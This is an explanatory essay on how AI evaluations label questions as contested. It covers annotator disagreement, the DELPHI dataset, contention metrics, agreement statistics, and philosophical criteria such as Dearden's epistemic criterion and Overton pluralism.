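# Measuring how contested a question is when annotators disagree about what is disputed

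## What is being measured, and why is it hard?

In AI research, an evaluation is a standardised test in which researchers give a language model a fixed set of questions and score its responses, usually against an answer key. Some evaluations test whether a model tells its user that a question is disputed. The answer key for these is harder to write because someone must first decide which questions are disputed. Researchers usually leave that decision to annotators, people who label questions or rate model responses, and annotators often disagree.

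It seems clear that a model should present "Is capital punishment ever justified?" as disputed, since people who know the same facts still reach opposite conclusions, and that it should not present "Is the Earth flat?" that way. "Is human activity the main cause of recent climate change?" is harder. Climate scientists overwhelmingly accept that it is, but a substantial share of the public in some countries does not. A response that presents the cause as an open debate would mislead the user about the science through false balance, which means presenting a well-established answer and a poorly supported one as equally credible. But a response that leaves out public doubt could also be incomplete, for instance if the user wants to understand why a climate bill has stalled.

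Developers' guidance does not settle such cases. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic asks its Claude models to represent multiple perspectives where there is "a lack of empirical or moral consensus", and to stay factually accurate on politically sensitive topics. Applying this rule requires first judging whether consensus is lacking, and among whom. Anthropic also lets businesses that build on Claude switch off balanced perspectives, for example on a service for debate practice, so the right response depends on the setting as well as the question.

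Schoolteachers faced the same problem long before AI developers did. In an interview with Kappan, a magazine for educators, the education scholar Diana Hess distinguished settled issues, where there is broad agreement that a particular decision is well-warranted, from open issues, which are matters of live controversy. Hess warned against teaching an open question of public policy as if it had a definitive answer. Sorting issues into these categories is difficult. *On Teaching Controversy*, Education Next's review of a book on classroom controversy, raises the question of who decides how much disagreement among experts makes an issue controversial.

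### Labelling the question and grading the response

A test of this kind contains two measurements. In labelling, annotators judge whether a question is contested. In grading, a person or a program judges whether a model's response acknowledges the dispute appropriately. Sun, Abzaliev and colleagues (2023) did both in *DELPHI*, and they had to make many decisions before scoring any model.

Sun and colleagues started from questions on Quora, a question-and-answer website, most of which were plain requests for information, such as how a reciprocating pump works. They used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 model to give the questions provisional controversy scores from 1 to 5. To include more questions likely to be disputed, they sampled about a third of those scored 4 or 5 and under 2% of those with lower scores, for a total of 29,201. Five human annotators then rated each question on how likely it was to provoke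 a strong emotional reaction from the general public, and how likely people were to hold diverse and opposing opinions on it. Sun and colleagues averaged the ratings and labelled a question "highly controversial" if both averages reached 4.0. This label applied to 2,281 questions, or 7.81% of the sample. They give "Does God exist?" as an example of a controversial question, and "Is the Earth flat?" as an example of one that provokes neither strong emotion nor opposing opinions. They then measured how often language models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, acknowledged the controversy.

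An error in labelling passes straight into grading. Suppose that a fraction *e* of the questions in a "contested" test set are in fact settled. If a model acknowledges a dispute on a share *a* of the truly contested questions and on a share *s* of the settled ones, its score is:

score = (1 − *e*) × *a* + *e* × *s*

With *e* = 0.1, an ideal model that acknowledges every real dispute and invents none (*a* = 1, *s* = 0) scores 90%. A model that says "people disagree about this" in response to every question (*a* = 1, *s* = 1) scores 100%, so the faulty labels rank the worse model first. Researchers can guard against this by adding settled controls, which are test questions with well-established answers where models lose points for needless hedging, but the labels on these controls can also be wrong.

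This arithmetic assumes that each question has a correct label, which annotators sometimes miss. That is reasonable for the question about the Earth's shape, but much less so for the climate question, where careful annotators could choose different labels without any of them making a mistake.

### Five votes, one label

The standard procedure removes disagreement. Researchers write guidelines, give each item to several annotators, take a majority vote and store the winner as the "gold" label, or "ground truth", which they later use to score models. They also report inter-annotator agreement, which is roughly how often two annotators give the same label, adjusted for matches expected by chance. Aroyo and Welty (2015) observe in *Truth Is a Lie* that the field has long treated high agreement as the mark of good data.

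Suppose five annotators label questions "contested" or "not contested". All five label capital punishment "contested", but only three label climate change that way. Majority vote gives both questions the same gold label, even though all ten pairs of annotators agree about capital punishment and only four agree about climate change. A model scored against these labels will therefore lose as many points for answering the climate question without mentioning a dispute as it would for doing the same on capital punishment.

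The label from the 3 to 2 vote could also easily change with a different panel. If 60% of a large pool of annotators would call a question contested, about 32% of random five-person panels would return the opposite label. If 95% of the pool would call it contested, fewer than one panel in 800 would do so. Even a unanimous vote is limited evidence of agreement, since a panel drawn from the pool that divides 60 to 40 would vote 5 to 0 for "contested" about 8% of the time.

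*DELPHI* averages its ratings, which loses information in a similar way. On a five-point scale, ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 average 4.0, and so do ratings of 5, 5, 5, 4 and 1. One annotator in the second group thinks the question is hardly controversial, but the average doesn't show this. According to *Empirical Methodology for Crowdsourcing Ground Truth* (2018), datasets usually fail to capture disagreement either because too few annotators take part to cover the range of opinion or because the method of combining their answers enforces a consensus.

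Majority voting can still be reasonable. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, accepts that a single ground truth makes sense where people largely agree, as on whether an image contains a bird or what the capital of Italy is. Annotators also dissent by mistake when they misread instructions, click the wrong button or lose concentration. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently around 25% of the time across four language tasks. One of the two dissenters on climate change might well vote differently next week. But a majority vote removes both mistakes and considered dissent, and if researchers keep only the winning label, nobody can later tell them apart.

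### Disagreement about the answer and about the dispute

People can disagree about a question at two levels. In first-order disagreement, they give different answers to the question. In second-order disagreement, they differ over whether the question is disputed, or whether the dispute is legitimate. Either kind can occur without the other.

| | People agree about whether it is disputed | People differ about whether it is disputed |
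|---|---|---|
| **People differ on the answer** | "Is capital punishment ever justified?" Supporters and opponents both recognise the dispute. | "Is human activity the main cause of recent climate change?" Some point to public doubt, others to scientific agreement. |
| **People do not differ on the answer** | "Is the Earth flat?" Nearly everyone says no and regards the matter as closed. | "Do childhood vaccines cause autism?", put to a group of paediatricians. All say no, but some call the question disputed because worried parents keep raising it. |

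Opinion polls could show the public equally divided on capital punishment and climate change, yet annotators might all agree on whether one question is contested and disagree about the other. Researchers therefore cannot label a question from a poll alone, unless they have already defined contestedness so that divided public opinion is enough.

In *DELPHI*, Sun and colleagues asked annotators to judge how the general public in the "Western world" would react to a question such as whether God exists, rather than to answer it themselves. They recruited native English speakers who had spent much of their lives in an English-speaking country in Western Europe. Two such annotators might hold identical religious beliefs and still give different ratings because they imagine the public differently. The labels also describe one population at one time, and may not hold for a user in Lagos or Jakarta.

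An annotator's own answer to a question probably affects whether they call it contested. For example, someone who doubts that humans are changing the climate has more reason to call that question open than someone who accepts it. If annotators' views do affect their labels, the make-up of a panel may decide a close vote, which is one reason to report results separately by group.

Researchers might try to remove the disagreement by telling annotators to treat as settled anything on which the relevant scientific bodies agree. The 3 to 2 vote on climate change would then probably become 5 to 0 for "not contested". In Aroyo and Welty's experience, however, more precise guidelines eliminated disagreement without improving the quality of the data, because they forced annotators into choices that the annotators may not have thought valid. For contestedness, this objection is weaker than it first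 appears, since such a rule at least makes clear which concept the researchers are measuring. But because the instructions would produce the unanimity, it would not be evidence that annotators, or the users they stand in for, see the question that way.

### From noise to signal

For decades, researchers treated disagreement among annotators as noise, even when they used methods more refined than a majority vote. Xu and Jurgens trace one influential family of these methods to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, whose method estimates each annotator's error rates and infers a single hidden true label for every item. An annotator who sincerely regards the climate question as settled will therefore look unreliable if most of the panel disagrees.

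Aroyo and Welty challenged this assumption in an early and much-cited 2015 paper. They had crowd workers read medical sentences and choose the relation between two highlighted terms. When a sentence described antibiotics as the first-line treatment for typhus, every worker chose "treats". Workers split on another sentence, which said that DDT was used to control the insects that carry typhus when antibiotics were in short supply, because it only implies that antibiotics treat the disease. Disagreement tracked the clarity of the sentence, so they called it "not noise but signal". They also found that the distribution of answers stabilized only at around 15 workers per sentence, three times the size of the panels in *DELPHI*, though they expected the number to vary by domain.

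They went further, claiming that outside mathematics truth is "entirely relative" and closely tied to consensus. Their experiments don't depend on a claim that strong, and don't support it. A vague sentence may have no single correct reading, but the Earth's shape doesn't depend on what a crowd thinks. Researchers can record annotators' disagreement about whether a question is disputed without concluding that the question has no answer.

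Plank's 2022 paper introduced the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between labels, as opposed to errors. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing views cannot all hold. On the climate question, an annotator who has scientists in mind and labels it settled may be right, and so may another who has voters in mind and labels it disputed. Plank also urged researchers to publish each annotator's label alongside, or instead of, the combined one, so that others can create labels that preserve the distribution of judgements.

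Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on data annotation from seven leading conferences between 2020 and 2025, and argue that the ground-truth paradigm still treats disagreement as technical noise. Disagreement can be informative, but some of it is noise. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) treat labelling as a measurement with several sources of variation, including item difficulty, annotator bias and situational noise. Their framework allows for tasks with one shared truth and tasks in which truth differs from person to person, and it includes a diagnostic for judging which description fits a given task better.

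Xu, Santosh and Plank (2026) take the most ambitious position so far in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*. They argue that researchers should preserve variation as an end in itself (*Selbstzweck* in German) because it embodies the plurality of human values, whether or not it improves a model's performance. Their main concern is preference data, in which people judge which of a model's responses is better and developers train on those judgments. They cite an analysis of two such datasets in which over 30% of examples contained disagreement and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. They accept that some settings require a single decision, and give the example of courts, which issue one binding ruling but record dissenting opinions. A test of acknowledgement could work similarly, with one working label for scoring and the full vote published beside it.

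Their argument applies only partly to contestedness. Annotators are the authority on which response they prefer, but they can be mistaken about how contested a question is. An annotator who says that climate scientists are evenly divided over the cause of recent warming is wrong, even if the dataset preserves that vote.

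## What makes a question contested?

Scholars define "contested" in conflicting ways, and whether an annotator has labelled a question correctly depends on the definition. On a social definition, a question is contested if people disagree about it. Some researchers add that the disagreement must matter to people or stir strong feelings. Philosophers of education have mostly debated an epistemic definition, on which a question is contested only if people could reasonably hold opposing answers. In the United States, whether humans evolved is contested on the social definition but not on the epistemic one, so two annotators who know the same facts could label it differently.

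### Counting disagreement

Leibniz defined a controversy as a question over which people hold contrary opinions. Dori-Hacohen, Jang and Allan (2017), in *Is Climate Change Controversial?*, quantify a similar idea as contention, the probability that two people picked at random from a population hold conflicting stances on a topic. They calculate contention for a specific population and allow for people who have no view, whereas most earlier work in computer science treated controversy as a single global quantity.

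Suppose a topic has *k* stances that exclude one another, and each person holds one of them or none. Pick one person at random, then pick again from the full population. If a share *p*₁ of the population holds one stance and a share *p*₂ holds another, the chance of drawing one person from each group is 2 × *p*₁ × *p*₂, because either could come first. Someone with no stance conflicts with nobody, so pairs that include such a person add nothing. Adding up the chances for every pair of different stances gives:

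unscaled contention = 2 × (*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ + …)

These are shares of the whole population, so they sum to less than 1 when some people have no stance.

The unscaled figure can never reach 1. It is highest when everyone takes a stance and the *k* groups are equal in size. The second person then matches the first with probability 1/*k*, so the maximum is 1 − 1/*k*, or (*k* − 1)/*k*. That is 1/2 for two stances and 2/3 for three. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues divide by this maximum so that contention runs from 0 to 1 whatever the number of stances. With two stances, dividing by 1/2 leaves:

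contention = 4 × *p*₁ × *p*₂

An even split scores 1, and a 90 to 10 split scores 0.36.

The measure was applied to two surveys from 2014, one of about 2,000 US adults and one of about 3,700 US members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a general scientific society. Both asked people to choose whether humans and other living things evolved or have always had their present form. Among the scientists, 98% chose evolution and 2% chose "present form", according to NCSE's *Views on evolution among the public and scientists*. Among the adults, 65% chose evolution and 31% chose "present form", according to Pew Research Center's *Evolution and Perceptions of Scientific Consensus* (2015). The remaining 4% of adults count as having no stance.

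- Scientists: 4 × 0.98 × 0.02 ≈ 0.08
- US adults: 4 × 0.65 × 0.31 ≈ 0.81

The same question is therefore close to consensus in one population and close to an even split in the other. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues likewise conclude that whether climate change is controversial depends on the population. In the same surveys, 87% of the scientists and 50% of the adults said that climate change was mostly due to human activity, according to Science Meets Religion's *Does public opinion always agree with scientific fact?*. That question offered three stances, so contention could have been at most about 0.35 among the scientists and 0.94 among the adults. AAAS members work in every field, so a survey of climate scientists alone would probably have found less disagreement.

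### What the number depends on

How a measure treats people with no stance can greatly change the result. In the 2016 US presidential election, contention between supporters of the two main candidates was 0.89 among voters. It fell to 0.31 when Dori-Hacohen and colleagues included the estimated 41.1% of eligible voters who did not vote, counting them as having no stance. Both people in a conflicting pair must hold a stance, so contention is multiplied by the square of the share who voted (0.589² × 0.89 ≈ 0.31).

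Few people would call the 2016 election mildly contested. Treating all non-voters as having no stance understates the division, because some surely preferred a candidate and stayed at home. Including people with no stance is still useful for specialist questions. Suppose 5% of the public has a view on how to interpret quantum mechanics, and those people split evenly. Contention is 1 among them and 0.0025 in the public as a whole. Researchers who label such a question have to decide which figure they want.

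The wording of a poll matters too. In 2019 Genetic Literacy Project's *Pew survey exposes Americans’ complicated views on evolution and religion* described how Pew randomly assigned people to different versions of its evolution question. When a single question offered evolution with or without God's help, 18% chose "present form" and 81% chose evolution, which gives a contention of about 0.58. When Pew first asked whether humans had evolved at all, and only then how, nearly a third chose "present form", much as in 2014. The single question probably lowered the "present form" share because religious respondents could see at once that they could accept evolution without denying God a role.

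Even with the wording fixed, contention depends on which answers researchers group together. In Pew's 2023–24 survey, 33% of US adults said humans evolved without any role for God, 47% said God guided or allowed evolution, and 17% said humans have always existed in their present form, according to NCSE's *Vast majority of Americans accept human evolution, new survey finds*. Contention is 0.54 if the two evolutionary answers count as one stance and 0.87 if they count as two. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues warn that scores may be hard to compare between questions with different numbers of stances, and the same problem arises here within a single question.

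Contention also changes over time. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues used Gallup polls to find that contention over the death penalty in the United States was low in the 1990s, when public support was high. A researcher who labelled questions by polling Americans at that time might not have counted the death penalty as disputed, though it seems an obvious example.

*Apolitical Intelligence?* (Rystrøm, 2023) used public contention to audit Delphi, a language model trained on crowdsourced moral judgements and unrelated to the *DELPHI* dataset. The audit covered US social issues and found no relationship between the model's uncertainty and public contention. This test assumes that a model should be less certain where people are more divided, which is plausible for the mostly moral and political questions in the audit. On evolution, the same test would penalise a model for being confident and right,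 because contention measures how divided people are, not which of them are correct.

### Importance, conviction and emotion

In February 2015 a photograph of a dress spread around the world because some people saw it as black and blue and others as white and gold. Contention was 0.88 in BuzzFeed's online poll on the colours and 1.00 among voters in the UK's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. Dori-Hacohen and colleagues say that putting "The Dress" and Brexit in the same category is a problem, because Brexit affected the fate of nations and nearly everyone soon forgot the dress.

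Dori-Hacohen and colleagues conclude that contention is only one dimension of controversy. They suggest adding conviction, which is how strongly people hold their opinions, and importance, which is roughly how much the issue affects the world. Conviction alone would not be enough, because people can be very sure about something trivial, such as the colour of a dress. They illustrate importance with ratings from visitors to iSideWith, a website that matches Americans with political candidates. Gun control and abortion were high in both contention and importance. Government incentives for trucks to run on alternative fuels were contentious but mattered little to people, while preserving national parks was somewhat important to them and caused little disagreement. The three-part model is a hypothesis. They didn't measure conviction, and they give no formula for combining the dimensions, so the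 model can't yet be used to decide whether a moderately divisive but very important question is more controversial than a very divisive but moderately important one.

Timmermans, Kuhn and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Controversy*, proposed a more detailed model and compared it with ordinary judgements. Drawing on social science, they define a controversy as a heated and polarised public debate among many participants that persists over time. On their definition, a debate must have all five features:

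- many people taking part
- opposing camps, with few people in between
- a public setting
- persistence, typically for years
- strong emotions

Timmermans and colleagues tested the model by showing crowd workers the opening paragraphs of 5,048 *Guardian* articles, each with five reader comments. About six workers judged each article, and 1,659 took part. The workers answered yes or no to whether the topic had each feature and whether it was controversial. In a regression, the five features together explained 59% of the variation in controversy scores. Strong emotion was the best predictor, followed by opposing views and then persistence. The number of people involved did not significantly improve the prediction once the other four features were included. Leaving out emotion reduced the variation explained to 48%, whereas leaving out opposing views reduced it only to 54%.

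So these workers' use of the word "controversial" was more closely related to emotion than to disagreement. The result may be somewhat inflated, since the same person answered all six questions about an article on one screen, and someone who found a topic controversial may have clicked "yes" throughout. The topics also came from newspapers, whose editors choose them partly because they interest the public. Still, the result gives some support to the design of *DELPHI*, whose two rating questions, on emotional reaction and opposing opinions, match the two strongest predictors.

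More recent evidence suggests that it is worth measuring how firmly people hold their opinions separately from how evenly those opinions are split. In *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026) collected 54,827 verdicts on 135 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They recorded the share of verdicts on the minority side and used a language model to estimate how many people on each side sounded certain. When the minority was smaller than about 30%, the majority was usually the more certain side. Near an even split, either side could be more certain, so counting verdicts would not have shown which side held its opinion more firmly.

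Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 2,159 participants judged a dilemma. Some then saw how Reddit users had divided on it, without any arguments. These participants changed their verdict or lost confidence in 15.9% of cases, compared with 5.3% in a control group. In other cases, they became more confident. If people respond similarly to chatbots, a model could shift what its users think by mentioning that a question is disputed, even if it gives no reasons for either side.

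Adding emotion and importance brings the measure closer to everyday usage, but it misses calm disputes. According to U.S. Intellectual History Blog's summary, the philosopher Emily Robertson holds that a question reaches maximum controversy only if, among other conditions, the parties are emotionally invested and matters of public concern are at stake. She treats disagreements solely among experts as a separate category that meets neither condition. A model asked about such a disagreement should presumably still tell the user that experts differ. If annotators rate questions by how angry people would get, the test set will contain few such questions.

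### Views that are not contrary to reason

None of these additions excludes a dispute in which one side is plainly wrong. Petrovic (2016) points out in *On the Nature of Controversy as Pedagogy* that if disagreement is enough to make something controversial, the historical fact of the Holocaust becomes controversial because a small number of people deny it. A numerical measure can avoid this result. If 1% of people denied the Holocaust and everyone else accepted it, contention would be only about 0.04. Evolution is a harder case for such a measure because many people wrongly reject it.

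The philosopher of education Robert Dearden proposed an alternative in 1981, which his successors call the epistemic criterion. Under this criterion, a matter is controversial if people can hold contrary views on it without those views being contrary to reason. Dearden worried that people could otherwise make any truth controversial simply by denying it. He used "reason" to mean the public knowledge and standards of evidence that people have developed by a given time, so a question that is open in one century can be settled in the next.

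The criterion's best-known defender is the philosopher Michael Hand, who applies it to morality as well as to facts. In *Moral education in the community of inquiry* (2020), Hand sorts moral standards by the strength of the arguments for them. He considers the reasons to keep promises and not to cheat decisive, so teachers should try to persuade pupils to accept those standards. He considers the arguments about eating meat inconclusive, so teachers should present both sides and let pupils decide. He also thinks teachers should help pupils reject the prohibition on homosexual acts, even though many people still accept it.

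Hand has offered several arguments for teaching this way:

- **Misrepresentation.** A teacher who presents a well-justified standard as a matter of reasonable disagreement gives pupils a false picture of the arguments, which Hand considers close to deception.
- **Respect for evidence.** Pupils who see a teacher stay neutral despite compelling evidence may conclude that evidence doesn't settle what to believe.
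- **Indoctrination.** If the evidence for a belief is inconclusive, a teacher can't reliably persuade pupils of it by reason alone, and so has to resort to manipulation or pressure.

Warnick and Smith (2014) objected to the argument about respect for evidence. When a mathematics teacher sets a problem without giving the answer, pupils don't conclude that it has none, because they understand that the teacher wants them to find it. Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, accepts this objection and raises another against the argument about indoctrination. Evidence can make a belief reasonable without making its denial unreasonable, and a teacher could pass on such a belief by giving good grounds for it.

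These objections matter less for AI models than for teachers. Someone who asks a chatbot whether vaccines cause autism usually wants an answer, and is unlikely to treat a neutral reply as a reasoning exercise. The argument from misrepresentation applies directly to AI models, because it is essentially the objection to false balance and does not depend on a theory of how children learn to reason.

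Although Tillson rejects two of Hand's arguments, he defends the criterion for what he calls momentous propositions, those on which being wrong or uninformed could do serious harm. His main example is that smoking greatly increases the risk of cancer. He thinks leaving people to make up their own minds about such claims is immoral as well as bad teaching. He suggests applying the criterion by following the consensus of the relevant experts. This is practical because neither teachers nor annotators can evaluate the evidence in every field.

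Labels that defer to expert consensus will sometimes lag behind the evidence. Tillson himself suggests that Darwin's theory may have counted as knowledge while scientists were still divided over it. Annotators may also misjudge what experts think, so researchers who want labels that reflect expert opinion would do better to look it up than to ask annotators. In the 2014 survey, 29% of US adults told Pew Research Center that scientists do not generally agree that humans evolved, and 52% said that scientists were divided over whether the universe began in a single event often called the Big Bang.

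### Whose reason?

The main objection to the epistemic criterion is that it needs a standard of reasonableness, and people disagree about that as well. Petrovic thinks Hand needs to explain where such standards come from and why they should hold everywhere. Dearden's definition partly answers this by tying reason to the knowledge of a particular time. But Petrovic also reports an argument by Brett Bertucio that modern moral debate has no coherent body of shared knowledge to appeal to. If that is right, whoever has the most power will decide which moral views count as reasonable, and the criterion will track social agreement after all.

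Philip Cam argues in *Directive teaching in the community of moral inquiry* (2020) that people from another background may see arguments that "we" find decisive as rationalisations of the standards of our own milieu. Cam has some sympathy with Hand's justification of basic moral standards, but does not find it decisive. Two philosophers who know the same argument therefore disagree about whether it settles the matter, as annotators do when they split over a label. Cooling had earlier accused Hand, in *The Epistemic Criterion* (2014), of being over-confident about how decisive reason can be. Sowey and Lockrobin accept more of Hand's position, but warn that teachers will sometimes mistake a controversial standard for an uncontroversial one.

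Hand calls the view that every moral standard is controversial "very implausible", because the reasons not to kill, steal or cheat are so strong. In *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), he also rejected the objection that sorting moral standards asks too much of teachers, and he still defended the criterion in *Revisited* (2026).

Hand seems right about clear cases, and a test could safely treat "Is it wrong to torture people for fun?" as settled. His critics' point is stronger for less clear cases, such as abortion or assisted dying. There, an annotator who applies the epistemic criterion has to judge how good each side's arguments are, which is much harder than estimating how many people hold each view. The criterion helps keep popular errors out of a test's labels, but it also makes those labels depend more on the annotator's judgement.

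### What public values leave open

Some philosophers appeal to shared political principles to try to avoid judging arguments. Petrovic defends the political criterion, on which a question is controversial when the public values of a liberal democracy do not entail an answer. He thinks those values settle the issue of homosexuality. Hand reaches the same result because he finds no reasonable argument on the other side. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy use a test they call political authenticity, which treats an issue as open if it is live in public life, for example on ballots, in courts or in party platforms. This test is closer to the social definition, but it is based on institutions instead of individual opinions.

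The political criterion suits questions about rights and laws. It helps little with factual questions, because the values of a liberal democracy do not settle whether humans evolved. It also gives different results in different countries, so applying it to a model with users in many countries would require knowing which public values apply. A related view, public reason liberalism, would limit what schools teach as true to what politically reasonable citizens could accept. Tillson (2023), in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling*, argues that this approach either has absurd consequences or undermines itself when it tries to avoid them.

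The table applies these definitions to five questions, taking the US public as the population. The judgements about what is reasonable are Hand's for the two moral questions and Tillson's for the dinosaur question.

| Question | Do people disagree? | Does it matter to many of them? | Can people reasonably hold opposing answers? | Do public values leave it open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did humans evolve? | Yes | Yes | No | Does not apply |
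| What colour was the dress? | Yes | No | No, it was black and blue | Does not apply |
| Are same-sex relationships wrong? | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Is it wrong to eat meat? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| What killed the dinosaurs? | Probably little | No | Yes | Does not apply |

Only the question about meat is contested in every column. If developers define "contested" by public disagreement, their evaluation would reward a model for presenting evolution as disputed, while an evaluation based on the epistemic criterion would penalise the same response.

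Some questions are hard to settle because people disagree about what a word in them means. The philosopher W. B. Gallie called such words essentially contested concepts. Walford's *Essentially Contested Concepts* lists Gallie's examples of "work of art", "democracy" and "Christian doctrine". Each group insists that only its own use is valid and defends it with arguments it considers conclusive, and no agreed usage could settle the matter. As Timmermans and colleagues summarise Gallie, these concepts imply a value judgement, have several parts that people can describe in rival ways, and can change with circumstances. Two people could agree on every fact about a country's elections, courts and newspapers and still disagree over whether it is a democracy. A good response to that question would explain the competing meanings, but a model could correctly report that opinion is divided without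 explaining them.

### The "or" in a reasonable answer

Research on pluralism in AI, which aims to build models that serve people with different values, often combines the social and epistemic definitions. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe several forms that such pluralism could take. In one, which they call Overton pluralism, a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question instead of choosing one. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if it meets either of two conditions:

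- there is suggestive, but inconclusive, evidence for it, or
- "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it.

They add that developers may impose further restrictions, for instance for safety.

Because the definition joins its criteria with "or", a popular answer can count as reasonable without evidence. The claim that humans have always existed in their present form fails the epistemic criterion because no suggestive scientific evidence supports it. But 31% of US adults chose it in 2014, which is a significant swath in the ordinary sense of the phrase. The claim therefore counts as reasonable, and an Overton-pluralistic model would have to present it alongside evolution.

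The formal definition places every reasonable answer in the window, whether or not a correct one exists. Sorensen and colleagues introduce the idea for questions with no single established correct answer, so developers could check for a correct answer first and consider reasonable ones only if they find none. This would close the question of evolution, but the formal definition doesn't include that step. Even with it, an overwhelming majority could close a question by agreeing on something false, because Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if it can be conclusively verified or if the overwhelming majority of people across various backgrounds would accept it.

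It is also unclear how large a "significant swath" is. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that researchers could poll people and set a minimum level of support. With a threshold of 20%, the "present form" answer would have counted as reasonable in 2014, when 31% chose it, but not in 2023–24, when 17% did. In Pew's 2019 experiment, it would have passed or failed depending on which version of the question people saw. Among AAAS scientists, it would have failed with 2% support. Researchers therefore also need to say whose support counts. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the kind of pluralism a model aims for from the people whose judgements define success, who might be a whole population, a country or a subgroup. Deciding which views should qualify is a further, partly political question.

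Sorensen and colleagues warn that a badly defined window could contribute to false balance, and suggest that a model's output might include the support or certainty for each answer. But support and certainty can conflict, so the output would need to include both. For a question about evolution, it could include the fact that a substantial minority of Americans reject evolution and the fact that the scientific evidence for evolution is overwhelming. Giving only the poll figures would make the two answers look much closer than they are.

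Replacing "or" with "and" would exclude creationism, but it would also exclude answers with evidence but few supporters. Some specialists argue that volcanic eruptions played a major part in killing the dinosaurs. Most people have probably never considered the idea, so it would fail a test of public support, and a model could leave it out without losing points.

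## How far do annotators agree about what is disputed, and why do they differ?

Annotators can share a definition of contestedness and still apply it differently. The largest direct evidence comes from *DELPHI*, for which in-house annotators at Apple spent more than 5,000 hours rating Quora questions. Sun and colleagues used a social definition, so annotators only had to estimate the public's reaction, not judge whose arguments were better. Even so, individual annotators agreed only weakly about both emotional reaction and opposing opinions.

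### Measuring agreement

Sun and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic that compares how much annotators disagree with how much they would disagree if someone had shuffled their labels at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Alpha is 1 when annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance, and negative when they agree less than that. For yes-or-no labels, the disagreement between two labels is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. For ratings, researchers can use the squared gap instead, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 4 against a 5. Alpha also works when ratings are missing, according to *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures. This is useful for *DELPHI*, where annotators could skip a question or say they did not understand it.

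Suppose two annotators label 100 questions and give the same label to 80 of them. Alpha still depends on what kind of questions they were:

| | Evenly mixed set | Mostly settled set |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "contested" | 40 | 5 |
| Both say "settled" | 40 | 75 |
| They differ | 20 | 20 |
| "Contested" as a share of all 200 labels | 50% | 15% |
| Expected disagreement | 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50 | 2 × 0.15 × 0.85 ≈ 0.26 |
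| Alpha | 0.60 | 0.22 |

Observed disagreement is 0.20 in both sets, but two labels drawn at random would match more often in the mostly settled set, so the annotators get less credit for matching. James describes an alternative, Gwet's AC1, that is more stable when one label is much more common than the other. It gives 0.60 for the first set and 0.73 for the second. Alpha's lower score for the mostly settled set is arguably more useful for a test of acknowledgement. Of the 25 questions in that set that at least one annotator called contested, both annotators called only five contested. A researcher who wanted a list of contested questions could not rely on either annotator alone.

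In *DELPHI*, alpha was 0.3504 for emotional reaction and 0.3512 for opposing opinions, so annotators disagreed about 65% as much as they would have by chance. This is "fair" agreement by a common rule of thumb, though James notes that critics consider such fixed thresholds too rigid for subjective tasks.

The mix of questions probably affected these figures too. About 84% of the sample came from questions that GPT-3.5 had scored 4 or 5 for controversy, but only 12% of those it scored 5 and 8% of those it scored 4 met the human threshold. The sample therefore contained many questions that seemed potentially controversial and relatively few that were obviously uncontroversial. Adding thousands of obviously controversial and obviously uncontroversial questions would probably have raised alpha without making annotators any better at judging the hard ones.

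Sun and colleagues also checked consistency using 3,160 questions that had a reworded duplicate in the sample. The scores for the two versions differed by less than one point in about 85% of cases for emotion and 87% for opposing opinions. They add that similar questions "were labelled as controversial in 86.12% of the cases". The wording suggests that when one question met the threshold for controversial, its duplicate also did 86% of the time, which would make the labels fairly consistent. It could also mean that 86% of all pairs had matching labels. Two labels drawn at random would match about that often, because only 7.81% of questions were "highly controversial".

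### Why an average is steadier than the people behind it

The average rating can be fairly steady even when individual annotators agree only weakly. Each rating can be treated as the question's underlying level (the average that a very large panel would give) plus a personal deviation. Averaging five ratings does not change the underlying level, but the deviations partly cancel, so the variance of their average is a fifth of that of a single deviation.

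Reliability can be expressed as the share of variation in ratings that reflects real differences between questions. If a single annotator's ratings have reliability *r*, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts the reliability of an average of *k* annotators:

reliability of the average = *k* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

Taking *DELPHI*'s alpha of 0.35 as *r*, five annotators give 1.75 ÷ 2.40, or about 0.73. Reaching 0.90 would take about 17.

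| Annotators per question | Predicted reliability of the average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.84 |
| 17 | 0.90 |

These figures are approximate, because the formula strictly applies to the intraclass correlation, a related measure for numerical ratings. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula by twice repeating the annotation of a well-known dataset of word-similarity ratings. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574, and averages of 13 ratings reached 0.940. From just two ratings per word pair, the formula closely predicted how reliability rose as more ratings were averaged.

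Wong and Paritosh argue that researchers who use averaged ratings should report the reliability of the average as well as the reliability of a single rater. The single-rater figure describes the labelling process, and the figure for the average describes the data people use. By that standard, *DELPHI*'s average ratings are considerably more reliable than an alpha of 0.35 suggests.

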